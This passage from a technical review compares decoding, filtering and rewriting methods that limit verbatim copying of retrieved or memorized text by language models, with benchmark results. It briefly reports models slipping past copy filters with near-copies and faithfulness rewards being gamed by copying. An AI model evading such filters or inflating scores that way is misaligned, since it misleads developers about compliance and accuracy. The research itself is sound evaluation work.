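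Two of the replacements are harmless, one abbreviates a word, and one misspells the operator's name. MemFree treats names and figures the same way as phrasing. If the answer had begun "Brae Line said repairs cost", the program would have rejected "£3.4". In the quoted ferry answer, it would have rejected "propeller", the sixth word of the quotation "after finding cracks in both propeller shafts", and the reader would have seen a different word inside quotation marks, credited to the *Herald*.

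Ippolito and colleagues found that when exact matches were blocked, models still produced near-copies with spelling mistakes, changed capitals or spacing, and substitutions such as "&" for "and". They call this cheating, but it requires no intent, because after a program rejects a token, the next most likely one is often a variant or fragment of the same word. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had a filter that withheld suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code, but it let through near-copies with altered spacing and capitals. The researchers also got Copilot to reproduce a famous function from a video game by giving the variables French names.

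With a small n, the MemFree filter blocks common phrases and long names, while a large n lets longer copied runs through. Even with n at 10, 89% of the reference summaries in a collection of US bills contained at least one n-gram that the filter would have blocked. Some of these were false alarms, but others were names of laws, such as "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974". The researchers suggest leaving legal documents and other acceptable sources out of the filter, but a developer must know which sources are acceptable to do this.

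### Adding noise or subtracting the source

Top-k perturbation adds random noise from a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to the logit of each of the k most likely tokens, so it needs no blocklist. The noise breaks up long copied runs because copying a run requires picking the right token every time.

The noise affects every token, copied or not. Wei and colleagues used k = 50 candidate tokens and noise with σ = 3. Without noise, a token whose logit is 4 higher than a rival's is about 55 times as likely. With that much noise, the rival ends up with the higher logit about one time in six, and any of the 48 other candidates could also overtake the original token. Rewording "after finding cracks" may be useful, but changing "£3.4" or "March" gives the reader a false fact.

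Reversed context-aware decoding (R-CAD) tries to be more selective. The original method, context-aware decoding, makes a model rely more on a supplied text so that it invents less. R-CAD does the opposite with text from the blocklist. At each step it runs the model once on the user's prompt x and once on a retrieved blocklisted text c, both followed by the answer so far, and computes

new logits = (1 + α) · logits(x) − α · logits(c)

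where α sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, each token's new probability is proportional to

p(token | x)^(1 + α) / p(token | c)^α

Suppose a model that hasn't read the *Herald* story gives "£3.4" and "£2" a probability of 5% each as the cost of the repairs. Given the story, the model puts them at 95% and 1%. With α = 1, the score for "£3.4" is 0.05²/0.95, or 0.0026, and the score for "£2" is 0.05²/0.01, or 0.25, so the wrong figure is 95 times as likely as the right one. This happens because R-CAD penalizes whatever the source makes more likely, which includes a news story's facts as well as its wording.

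Wei and colleagues measured this effect on a model trained to memorize news articles. They scored its answers to questions about the articles by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer and penalizes both missing and extra words. The model scored 40.5 out of 100 without R-CAD. When R-CAD retrieved the right article for every question, the score fell to 14.9 with α = 1, 8.3 with α = 2 and 5.7 with α = 3. The loss is smaller in ordinary use because R-CAD applies the subtraction only if the retrieved text closely matches the prompt. However, running the model twice cuts its speed by about half.

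They classify R-CAD as a method for memorized text only, probably because of its formula. In RAG, the user's prompt x already contains the passage. If c is the same passage, the two runs produce similar logits, so the subtraction has little effect and the model keeps copying. Removing the passage from x would prevent this, but then the model would have no source for its answer.

### Testing with the articles in the prompt

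For the RAG part of their benchmark, CoTaEval, Wei and colleagues put the full blocklisted text in the prompt, along with the opening words that the model had to continue. They used 1,000 CNN articles and 500 book extracts, choosing texts that Llama 2 could predict easily to make copying likely. They compared the continuations with the originals on eight similarity measures and combined the results into each method's win rate against the others.

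To check that the models could still use the facts, they asked 500 questions about the same articles and 500 about articles that were not on the blocklist, and scored the answers by F1. For books, they scored the models' summaries against reference summaries by ROUGE-L. The table shows the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The F1 scores have a margin of error of up to about three points.

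| Model and method | News: win rate (%) | News: F1, blocked articles | News: F1, other articles | Books: win rate (%) | Books: summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no control | 25.4 | 53.9 | 55.8 | 23.8 | 15.3 |
| 7B, system prompt | 59.1 | 54.3 | 56.4 | 43.5 | 14.6 |
| 7B, perturbation | 46.8 | 19.1 | 10.2 | 57.4 | 13.3 |
| 7B, MemFree | 45.7 | 47.3 | 53.9 | 51.2 | 14.7 |
| 70B, no control | 15.9 | 59.5 | 62.4 | 18.2 | 15.6 |
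| 70B, system prompt | 28.4 | 59.4 | 61.6 | 26.3 | 13.6 |
| 70B, perturbation | 68.9 | 12.0 | 7.7 | 73.0 | 14.5 |
| 70B, MemFree | 62.8 | 51.4 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 15.2 |

The system prompt, the best of six the researchers tried, told the model not to violate copyright in books, news or lyrics. For the 7B model, it had the highest win rate on news and did not reduce accuracy. It works by making the model refuse, so it may change nothing when the model does not refuse. In one case, the 7B model gave identical output with and without the prompt, copying 154 consecutive words from a court report. The prompt was much less effective for the 70B model.

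Perturbation had the highest win rate for the 70B model but lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 61.9 to 36.1. Its book summary scores barely fell, which suggests that they were too low to begin with to reveal much about accuracy.

With n = 6, MemFree lowered F1 on blocked articles by 6.6 points for the smaller model and 8.1 for the larger, but by only about two points on other articles. The drop on blocked articles is the one that matters for RAG, because the answer has to come from them. In a separate comparison on the 7B model, raising n to 12 restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, and raising it to 24 restored the rest. The win rate fell from 63.0% to 48.4% and then 43.0%, as longer copied runs got through.

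MemFree made the model's outputs less accurate. Given an article about "the 2008 Atlantic hurricane season", the model with MemFree wrote the year as "200". It also wrote "issueda" and "disipated". The article forecast up to 16 named storms and major hurricanes of Category 3 or above, which the model changed to 15 storms and Category 2. Without MemFree, the model copied all of these figures correctly. MemFree also caused an error in an arithmetic problem unrelated to the blocklist, changing the correct total of $12,000 to "$12,00".

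In another example, about maternal deaths in Peru, MemFree cut the longest shared run from 139 words to four, while embedding similarity fell only from 0.98 to 0.90. Wei and colleagues consider the remaining similarity a possible copyright risk, though an accurate summary would also score highly.

CoTaEval measures copying when a model continues an article and accuracy when it answers questions, but it does not measure how much the answers copy, which is an important gap in a test of RAG. The system prompt's good result may therefore show only that the smaller model can distinguish a request to reproduce an article from a question about it.

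### Results on other models

Wei and colleagues tested two other model families. On Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, MemFree raised the win rate on news from 16.4% to 71.8% but lowered F1 on the blocked articles by seven points. The system prompt raised the win rate only to 18.7%, possibly because Google had not trained Gemma 2 to use system prompts. On DBRX, a larger open model, the prompt that had worked best on Llama 2 did slightly worse than no prompt, while DBRX's own prompt raised the win rate from 28.2% to 38.3%.

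Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025), in *SCOPE*, ran CoTaEval's news and book tests on Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. With no control, Gemma 2 had an F1 of 60.9 on the blocked articles. Wei and colleagues recorded a similar 62.9 with the articles in the prompt, so the articles were probably in the prompt here too. MemFree again lowered F1 by about five points on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, and perturbation again reduced it to below 15. R-CAD lowered F1 by only 2.4 points on Gemma 2 and 0.5 on Llama 3, far less than in Wei and colleagues' worst case. The difference may depend on how often the subtraction took place.

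Their own method, also called SCOPE, had the highest win rate on both models, about 70%, and lost no more than 1.5 points of F1 on blocked articles. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, most of which are inactive at any moment. For each feature, the researchers estimated the probability that it is more active on a copyrighted text than on a general one, and they selected the highest-scoring features. During generation, SCOPE sets any of these features to zero when its activity passes a threshold.

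The win rate is promising for accuracy, but it does not measure how much copying remains. It is also unclear what the features represent. Copyright depends on who wrote a text and when, but an internal feature is more likely to respond to the style of a novel or a news report. If so, SCOPE might also suppress passages from public-domain novels, or from the *Herald*'s archive when the *Herald* itself runs the system.

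All of these models date from 2023 or 2024 and are much weaker than those in use in late 2026. MemFree lowered accuracy by about four to eight points in every news test in the two papers that used n = 6 or, in the SCOPE paper, that paper's own setting. A stronger model might choose better replacements after a rejection, but it would still have to replace names and figures that fall at the end of a listed run.

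### Anchored Decoding

Anchored Decoding (He et al., 2026) combines two models instead of using a blocklist. One is a capable but "risky" model, such as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and the other is a "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text. At each step, the method mixes the two models' probabilities and limits how far the result can move from the safe model's.

The limit comes from a criterion called near access-freeness, which Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in 2023. An author who never had access to a book cannot have copied it, and by analogy a model that behaves almost like one without access should rarely copy. To measure the difference between two distributions p and q, He and colleagues mainly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

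D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. The result is zero if p and q are identical, and its unit is the nat. A system with output distribution p satisfies the criterion with budget K if, for every prompt x,

D( p(· | x) ‖ p_safe(· | x) ) ≤ K

Checking every possible answer is impossible, but the divergence of a whole answer equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. The system can therefore limit each step, and the total will stay within K. Given a limit for the step, the distribution closest to the risky model is a weighted geometric mean of the two:

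p*(token) = (1/Z) · p_safe(token)^(λ/(1+λ)) · p_risky(token)^(1/(1+λ))

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the system solves for λ at every step. When λ = 0, the system uses only the risky model, and as λ grows, it moves towards the safe one.

For example, suppose there are only two candidate tokens. The risky model gives them probabilities of 98% and 2%, and the safe model gives them 10% and 90%. With λ = 1, the geometric means are √(0.98 × 0.10) = 0.313 and √(0.02 × 0.90) = 0.134, which become 70% and 30% after scaling. This mixture uses about 1.0 nat of the budget, while the risky model's unchanged probabilities would use about 2.2 nats.

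Steps where the models agree use little of the budget, and the system saves the rest for later steps. The system also subtracts a "prefix debt" from the budget at the start, based on the five prompt tokens that the risky model predicts most strongly compared with the safe one. If the prompt looks like the opening of a memorized novel, the safe model therefore controls the start of the answer, which helps because memorized copying tends to start early.

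He and colleagues measured copying on the CopyBench novels, factual accuracy on biographies, and fluency on a five-point scale. The table shows each method's best scores on one pair of models, Llama 3.1 70B and TinyComma, a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters that the researchers built for the purpose. It includes only settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. CP-Fuse also balances the two models' probabilities, but without an adjustable budget. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words from the small model and the rest from the large one.

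| Method | Share of claims supported | Fluency (out of 5) | Time per token, relative to the risky model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 | – |
| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.18 | 1.0 |
| R-CAD | 0.37 | 3.38 | 2.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 | 1.3 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 | 1.3 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 | 1.1 |

Anchored Decoding reached the 75% mark on all six pairs of models. MemFree reached it only on this pair, and a system prompt reached it on none. For models that split text into tokens differently, combining the probabilities one byte at a time gave similar results.

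The test results are more convincing than the guarantee, which can be loose. He and colleagues tried budgets from 0.1 to 20 nats per token on answers of up to 200 tokens, so the total budget K ranged from 20 to 4,000 nats. If the safe model gives each token of a 20-token sentence a probability of 1%, producing that sentence with certainty uses 20 × ln(100), or about 92 nats, so a total budget of 100 nats does not rule it out. Even K = 20 by itself would allow the sentence in up to about 22% of answers.

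### Why the bound does not stop copying from the prompt

He and colleagues state that they did not consider copyrighted text supplied in the prompt. Their definitions suggest that the outcome in that case depends on whether the safe model also receives the passage, but this is an inference, not one of their results.

If the safe model's prompt contains the retrieved text, the safe model can copy from it, as any language model can. If it gives each successive token of a passage a probability of 0.9 once copying has begun, it will produce a given 20-token run with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The safe model alone would then copy the run in about one answer in eight, and the bound can't guarantee that the combined system copies it less often. The combined system could copy the run with certainty using only 20 × ln(1/0.9), or 2.1 nats, compared with 92 nats in the example above, so a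 budget of 0.11 nats per token would be enough. Near access-freeness assumes that the safe model has had no access to the text, which is false when the text is in its prompt.

If the safe model receives only the question about the ferry, both the *Herald*'s wording and its facts use more of the budget. Without the story, the safe model might give March a probability of one in 12, the propeller shafts one in 100 and £3.4 million one in 1,000. Stating all three with certainty would use 2.5 + 4.6 + 6.9, or 14 nats. At 0.1 nats per token, a 30-token answer has a budget of 3 nats, which is too little for the £3.4 million figure alone. At 0.5 nats per token it has 15, which covers the facts and leaves one nat for everything else. When the budget runs out, the system falls back on the safe model, which would have to produce a repair cost without the story.

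A well-chosen budget might still allow the facts and block a long copy, since ordinary wording uses less of it than the *Herald*'s wording does. But the right budget would depend on how surprising the facts are, and people often use RAG to find facts that a model could not have predicted. He et al. note a milder version of this problem for memorized text, where their method may suppress rare facts that only the larger model has learned.

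Giving the safe model a list of facts from the story, instead of the story itself, would make it easier for the system to state those facts while still making it hard to copy the wording. But a developer with an accurate list could also give the main model the list instead of the story, and then the main model could not copy the *Herald*'s sentences from its prompt.

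## Finding and rewriting copied text after the answer is written

A token-by-token filter must choose each replacement before the rest of the sentence is written, which is how MemFree produced "200" instead of 2008. A system that waits until the answer is finished can search the whole text for copied runs and have a model reword them, without needing access to the logits. The reader has to wait longer, though, and the rewording can introduce new errors.

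### How BloomScrub works

Zhang and colleagues built a system of this kind, BloomScrub, for memorized text. The developer first breaks every text in the blocklist into overlapping runs of 25 characters, ignoring differences in spacing, punctuation and capitals, and stores the runs in a Bloom filter. For each question, the system then does the following:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. The program looks up every 25-character run of the answer in the filter and merges hits at adjacent positions into one quote, so that k hits in a row make a quote of 25 + k − 1 characters.
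3. If the longest quote is shorter than a threshold τ, the reader gets the answer.
4. Otherwise, a second model paraphrases the answer, with an instruction to "completely rewrite" the longest quote, and the program returns to step 2.
5. If a long quote remains after a set number of rewrites (five in the tests), the system can abstain and reply only that it is unable to respond.

With τ at 50, BloomScrub would rewrite the "Staff" sentence about the ferry and leave the "Crews" sentence unchanged. The 54-character run in the "Staff" sentence would produce 30 hits.

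### What the certificate covers

Zhang and colleagues call the method certified because, with abstention switched on, no answer containing a run from the blocklist longer than τ can reach the reader. The guarantee depends on the Bloom filter, which never misses a stored run. A poor rewriting model makes the system refuse more often but can't make it exceed the limit, and false positives in the filter cause only unnecessary rewrites and refusals.

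The guarantee covers only texts in the filter, so a new article is unprotected until the developer adds it. It does not cover paraphrase, or a copied passage with enough small changes, because one changed word splits a long quote in two. The limit also applies to each run separately, so a response can still contain many copied words in shorter runs. In the worst response to the CNN test described below, BloomScrub reduced the total number of words in shared runs only from 117 to 84. The responses were about 150 words long.

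Abstention also makes the system refuse some harmless answers. Without it, 10.9% of responses in one test and 5.6% in the other still contained a quote longer than 50 characters after rewriting. Many of these quotes included names that the rewriter could not sensibly change, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which is 62 characters long. Abstention reduced both rates to zero, so in the first test it must have replaced about one response in nine with a refusal.

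### Results on two sets of news articles

Zhang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 28,000 *New York Times* articles, and separately on 10,000 from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They gave the model the first 200 tokens of an article and compared its continuation with the next 200. An unmodified copy of the same model did the rewriting. The table shows the results without abstention. A larger model scored responses from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, here meaning how well they matched the information in the real continuation. F1 again comes from separate questions about the articles.

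| Method | *Times*: longest copied run (characters) | *Times*: F1 | *Times*: faithfulness | CNN: longest copied run (characters) | CNN: F1 | CNN: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 542 | 47.9 | 2.2 | 314 | 27.7 | 2.8 |
| System prompt | 542 | 44.2 | 2.3 | 575 | 27.4 | 2.6 |
| MemFree | 73 | 45.0 | 2.0 | 164 | 25.8 | 2.7 |
| R-CAD | 291 | 47.9 | 2.0 | 218 | 27.7 | 2.4 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 47.8 | 2.1 | 50 | 27.7 | 2.5 |

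BloomScrub's longest copied passage was by far the shortest among the methods compared. On win rate, which measures average copying, it narrowly beat R-CAD on the *Times* articles (55.7% against 54.8%) but lost to it on the CNN set (52.7% against 65.3%). Telling the rewriter which quote to change also reduced copying. Without that instruction, the share of responses with a quote of more than 50 characters rose from 10.9% to 16.8% on the *Times* set and from 5.6% to 12.1% on the CNN set.

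The F1 scores are a poor measure of the harm that rewriting does. GPT-4o wrote the questions about the *Times* articles so that each had an answer of two or three words, too short to contain a 50-character quote, so BloomScrub would have had almost nothing to rewrite. The faithfulness scores are more informative, and they fell slightly, by 0.1 on the *Times* set and 0.3 on the CNN set. Abstention lowered each by another 0.1.

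A worked example in the paper shows the errors a small drop can involve. The model had written about Ali Hassan al-Majeed, the Iraqi official known as Chemical Ali, and the program needed two rounds of rewriting. After the first, the text began "The notorious chemical nickname was a key figure". After the second, it called him an "infamous chemical engineer" and no longer named him. The second round was supposed to reword a 68-character quote about a poison gas attack, but the rewriter deleted the sentence, including the figure of 5,000 victims. The draft had also said that officials delayed his execution for political rather than legal reasons, but the final version attributed the delay to the complexity of the trials and the need for thorough investigations.

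These tests measured memorized text, since the prompts contained only the opening of each article. The reduction in copying should carry over to RAG fairly well, because the program examines the finished answer regardless of how the copied words got there. The faithfulness results are harder to apply to RAG, because the rewriter in the tests had no source to show that al-Majeed was not an engineer, while a RAG system has one.

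### Rewriting when the passages are known

A RAG system needs to search only a few passages. Five articles of 1,000 words contain roughly 30,000 overlapping 25-character runs, few enough to store in an ordinary lookup table. Unlike a Bloom filter, the table gives no false alarms and can record which article and sentence each run came from. The system can then check the original sentence to see whether the copied run is a phrase worth changing or a proper name.

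BloomScrub paraphrases the whole answer every time, which risks introducing errors into correct sentences. A RAG system could rewrite only the sentence that contains the copied run. It should check marked quotations against the source instead of rewriting them.

Each rewrite then needs two checks, one for copying and one for accuracy. Suppose the rewriter turns the second sentence of the copied ferry answer into "Repairs cost Brae Line £3.4 million more than first estimated." This no longer copies the *Herald* at any length, but it repeats the mistake in the free paraphrase. A program that compares names and numbers would pass it, because "Brae Line" and "£3.4 million" are both still there. A checker, a model that estimates whether a passage supports a sentence, should send it back to the rewriter. The next attempt might be "Brae Line, which runs the ferry, put the repairs at £3.4 million,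 roughly double the first estimate", which passes both checks.

Checking is easier here than in most RAG systems because the program already has the source sentence to compare, but a checker can still miss a subtle change. The same version must pass both checks, because a rewriter that fixes a mistake by returning to the source's wording may copy it again.

If several attempts to rewrite a sentence fail, the system could drop it and link to the article, or show a short exact quotation, rather than waste the rest of the answer by refusing the whole question. If it quotes, the guarantee would cover only unmarked copying, and quotations would need their own limit. Zhang and colleagues did not test any of this, so it is unclear how often a RAG system would need to rewrite or how much accuracy it would lose.

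### Filters that companies offer

Several companies check their models' output for copied text, but their documentation describes comparing it with public or known text, not with the passages a developer supplies.

| Filter | Compares the output with | Published limit | When it finds a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Public code on GitHub | About 150 characters | Discards the suggestion or shows its source |
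| Google's Gemini API | Copyrighted training data | None | Stops the answer |
| Microsoft's protected material detection | Known lyrics, news, recipes and selected web pages | 200 characters for news, 11 words for lyrics | Flags the text, which the developer can block |

GitHub introduced Copilot's 150-character filter in June 2022, according to its *Preview* (2022). It soon decided that blocking didn't suit everyone and planned to show developers where matching code came from and under which licence. Copilot can now either block a match or show its source and licence. According to GitHub, Copilot compares each suggestion, along with about 150 characters of the surrounding code, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub, which is refreshed every few months. GitHub reports that matches typically occur in under 1% of suggestions. The search doesn't cover private repositories, so Copilot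 could repeat a company's confidential code from the prompt without a warning.

The Gemini API can end an answer with the code RECITATION. Google's developer reference, *Generating content*, doesn't explain what triggers this code, but it describes a related field for passages "recited" from copyrighted material in the model's training data. The API reports retrieved sources in a separate field, which suggests that the check is meant for memorized text.

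In practice, it also seems to interrupt answers based on documents in the prompt. In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, Daniel reported that it cut off a legal assistant's summaries of contracts, leases and court reports that users had uploaded. Google's message was that the output "may contain material that resembles existing copyrighted works". Another developer had the same problem when using Gemini's file search, a RAG tool, on only their own files (*Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search*). In *Encountering the finishReason*, a third developer noted that some blocked answers came with a link to the same text on the open web.

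A few complaints can't show how common the problem is. The links suggest that the filter looks for public text in the output however it got there, and standard lease clauses are often on the web. If so, the filter could block a tenant's summary of their own lease but let through a news story published an hour ago.

Microsoft's text filter has the most detailed published limits. It treats more than 200 characters of any news article as harmful, whether the text is identical or substantially similar. The limit for lyrics is 11 words, the length of the extracts in the Infopaq case, though Microsoft doesn't say why it chose that number. For recipes, the limit is 40 characters of stories or creative descriptions, but lists of ingredients are acceptable at any length. The "selected web content" category covers only WebMD. The companion filter for code doesn't cover code added to GitHub after April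 6, 2023.

The copied ferry answer has 179 characters, so it would be within Microsoft's limit for news even if the *Herald* were in the company's database. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a separate tool, groundedness detection, which tests whether the developer's own documents support an answer. A developer could use it to check rewrites, but it doesn't look for copying, and a perfect copy of the *Herald* story should pass. To limit copying from retrieved passages, the developer would have to write their own matching program.

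### Delay, streaming and cost

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing text as the model writes it. MemFree can do this with almost no delay because it checks each token before showing it. BloomScrub needs the complete answer first, so the reader would see nothing until any rewriting is finished. At 100 tokens per second, the wait for a 200-token answer would be two seconds with no rewrites, four with one and 12 with five, plus the time for any checks.

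Checking and rewriting an answer may require only modest extra computation in a RAG system. To write its first draft, the model has to read five retrieved articles, or about 6,500 tokens. A rewrite requires reading and writing only the 200-token answer, and a checker that knows which article to consult reads about 1,300 tokens. R-CAD, by comparison, runs the model twice for every token.

Checking the answer in chunks shortens the wait. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds back one or more pieces of the answer until the filter has scanned them, and an alternative mode that streams the answer without waiting for the scan. An example in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* uses chunks of 200 tokens with 50 tokens of context. For a copying filter, the context has to be at least as long as the copying limit, or a copied run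 that crosses from one chunk to the next could go undetected. A RAG system could also hold back one sentence at a time and rewrite it if necessary. The reader would then wait for a sentence instead of the whole answer, but the rewriter could not reorganize material across sentences.

If text is checked only after it is shown, the filter may catch copying too late. Microsoft promises that its delayed filter will flag offending text within about 1,000 characters. By then, the reader could have seen the copied ferry answer and several more like it. Customers also pay for everything the model wrote before the filter stopped it.

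The delayed filter also affects legal protection. Microsoft promises to defend business customers against some copyright claims over its models' output, but this does not cover text that the delayed filter flags only after the reader has seen it. *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists Microsoft's conditions. For open-ended text generation on the Azure OpenAI service, the customer must instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test the product for copied output, keep the results, and set the protected-material filter to block matches.

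## Why training for faithfulness increases copying

Developers can use faithfulness checkers during training as well as on finished answers, rewarding a model for sentences that the retrieved passages support. Copied sentences nearly always pass the check, so a model can earn the reward by copying. The developer may then need a filter to remove the copied text that training encouraged.

### Older evidence from summaries and search engines

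Researchers first noticed the problem in summarization. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) observed that models made more factual errors the further they strayed from an article's wording. Other researchers then proposed ways to reduce these errors. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the improved models wrote better summaries or just copied more.

Researchers measured how much accuracy a model gains from copying alone. They sorted a collection of news headlines into four groups by copy coverage, the share of each headline copied from its article, and trained the same model, BART, separately on each group, without any technique for improving accuracy. Three annotators then judged the accuracy of 200 headlines from each version. The version trained on the least copied headlines produced headlines with 50% coverage, and the annotators approved 72%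 of them on average. Average approval was 80% for the version with 61% coverage, 87% at 74% coverage and 89% at 87% coverage. A new method is real progress only if its approval is higher than copying alone would give at the same coverage.

| System | Copy coverage (%) | Faithfulness (%) | Expected from copying alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all headlines | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
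| Training on checked words only | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

The last column uses straight-line interpolation between neighbouring points on the curve. Loss truncation and training only on words that a checker accepts both looked like improvements over ordinary BART, but they also copied more, and neither reached the curve. Loss truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts worst. On a second collection, of how-to articles, training only on accepted words did better than the curve.

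Ladhak and colleagues' selector took one headline from each of the four versions and chose the least copied one that a checker classified as faithful. It copied less than ordinary BART and was slightly more accurate. When the researchers used human judgements instead of the checker, faithfulness reached 98% at a coverage of only 64%, so a model can be accurate without much copying if its faithful outputs can be reliably identified.

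Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, made trained models copy less while they were writing. Their program multiplied a summary's probability by a discount for each copied fragment f:

discount = 2^(−|f|² / h²)

Here |f| is the fragment's length and h is the length at which the discount is one half. With h = 4, one copied run of four words halves the probability, two separate runs of four cut it to a quarter, and a single run of eight cuts it to a sixteenth.

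On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, annotators found 91% of the sampled sentences accurate with no discount, 87% with h = 4, and 77% with h = 2. A reward for copying raised the figure to 95%. On a collection where each summary covers several articles, accuracy fell from 74% with no discount to 54% with h = 2, so the same discount reduced accuracy more on harder material. One article was about a panda cub's five-minute online debut. In the least copied of its three summaries, the cub had been born that day and the birth had lasted five minutes.

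Commercial search products showed a similar pattern. For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 questions to each of four services early that year. Bing Chat's citations supported their sentences most often (89.5%), and its wording was closest to the cited pages, but annotators rated it least useful on average (4.34). YouChat had the least reliable citations (63.6%) and the highest usefulness rating (4.62).

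Across the four services, citation precision had a correlation of −0.96 with usefulness and 0.80 with similarity to the source. Four services are very few for a correlation, and the ratings differed by less than 0.3, but one example makes the explanation plausible. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Its citations supported these statements, which had little to do with the question.

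### What copying does to a faithfulness score

Pham and colleagues give a formula for the effect of copying on the usual score, the share of an answer's sentences that the checker supports. Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that their sentence test counts as copied, s_c the share of copied sentences that the checker supports, and s_a the same share for authored sentences. The copied sentences contribute ρ · s_c to the score R and the authored ones contribute (1 − ρ) · s_a. Adding these and rearranging gives

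R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the checker marks copied sentences as supported more often than sentences the model writes itself, copying more raises the score without making the model's own sentences more reliable.

RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported statements, provides realistic values for s_a and s_c. Among its 131,087 sentences, 12.2% of the authored ones and 1.9% of the copied ones contained errors, so s_a is 0.878 and s_c is 0.981.

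| Share of sentences copied | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| 0.4 | 0.878 + 0.4 × 0.103 | 0.919 |
| 0.7 | 0.878 + 0.7 × 0.103 | 0.950 |

To reach 0.950 without copying, a model would have to cut its error rate from 12.2% to 5%.

The table holds both error rates constant as copying increases, but they may change. A model probably copies simple statements more often and uses its own words for the harder task of combining several facts, so some of the 0.103 gap could come from sentence difficulty rather than copying. The direction of the effect is still clear, because the checker that Pham and colleagues used for training rejected authored sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones in all 16 combinations of model and question set they examined.

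The checker also favoured close paraphrase, accepting 91% of the authored sentences most similar to a passage but only 75% of the least similar. Training on its judgements would therefore encourage a model to stay close to the source even if something prevented exact copying. Developers can get the same effect without training. When Pham and colleagues generated eight answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, the answers they kept contained more copying than average for every model and question set.

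### The case for more copying

Long and colleagues deliberately trained models to copy more. They had compared the six models whose answers make up RAGTruth and found that the ones that copied more made fewer unsupported statements. They concluded that a model should reuse the passage's wording when it can, because rewording can introduce errors and copied text shows the reader where a claim came from.

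They first tried three ways of prompting a model to copy:

- CP-Order has the model extract relevant sentences word for word and put them in a sensible order.
- CP-Link does the same but lets the model add transitions of up to 15 words.
- CP-Refine has one model write an answer and another review it, for up to five rounds, until the answer copies enough.

With CP-Order, the answer about the ferry would probably begin "Engineers pulled it from the route", without saying what "it" was. Because the method extracts whole sentences, the answer would also include the warning about winter sailings, which the reader didn't ask about.

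The table compares the three methods with two ordinary prompts on DeepSeek-V3, the largest model tested. Faithfulness is an average over two checkers and three question sets. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so a lower figure suggests more fluent writing.

| Prompt | Faithfulness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Rely strictly on the passages | 71.9 | 42.6 |
| Rely on the passages and add citations | 74.6 | 31.3 |
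| CP-Link | 80.5 | 32.8 |
| CP-Order | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| CP-Refine | 88.9 | 26.1 |

The faithfulness scores are weaker evidence than they seem because the checkers that produce them favour copied text. A separate comparison is more convincing. In it, a language model judged pairs of answers for distorted facts and invented causal links, and CP-Refine did best on three of the four models tested.

Long and colleagues then used these prompts to produce training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. For each question, they generated three copied answers and three ordinary ones, discarded those that were unfaithful, irrelevant or clumsy, and had a language model rank the rest. If the correct answer was known, they added it to the end of the best copied response and wrong answers to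 the other copied responses, a step they call stamping. The process needed only 365 questions with their passages, compared with 10,000 to 32,580 training examples for the rival methods.

They tested the resulting models, called CopyPasteLLM, on FaithEval, whose passages contradict common knowledge. The model has to answer according to the passage, even if it describes a moon made of marshmallows. Versions based on three small models scored between 89% and 93%, 12 to 25 points above the best rival method for each. GPT-4o had scored 47.5% on the same test, and larger models often did worse than small ones, probably because they relied more on knowledge from training.

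FaithEval also supplied 241 of the 365 training questions. Long and colleagues removed these from the test, but their models had trained on the same kind of question and the rival models had not. ConFiQA, another set with false passages, is a fairer test because none of the training questions came from it. The Llama 3 version scored between 81% and 87% on ConFiQA's three parts. It beat the rival models that had not trained on ConFiQA but scored lower than one that had, which scored 88% to 92%. Copying also helped when the passages were true, raising average accuracy from 90.3% to 95.7%.

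Copying explained only part of the gain. Without stamping, accuracy on ConFiQA often fell nearly to that of the untrained model. Training on ordinary answers without the copied ones also gave worse results than the full method. The copied examples therefore helped, but the model also had to learn to commit to the passage's answer.

The method works best when a passage states the answer outright. PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, separates those on which experts readily agreed from those they had to discuss. Training raised the Llama 3 model's accuracy from 75% to 87% on the first group but only from 49% to 51% on the second, where the Llama 3.1 model got slightly worse. More copying doesn't always help. CoCoLex, a rival method, had a copy coverage of 0.99, but its FaithEval responses contained the correct answer only 18% of the time, which suggests that it copied without selecting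 what was relevant. CopyPasteLLM had a coverage of 0.84, compared with 0.55 for a model told to rely strictly on its passages.

### What happens when the score becomes the reward

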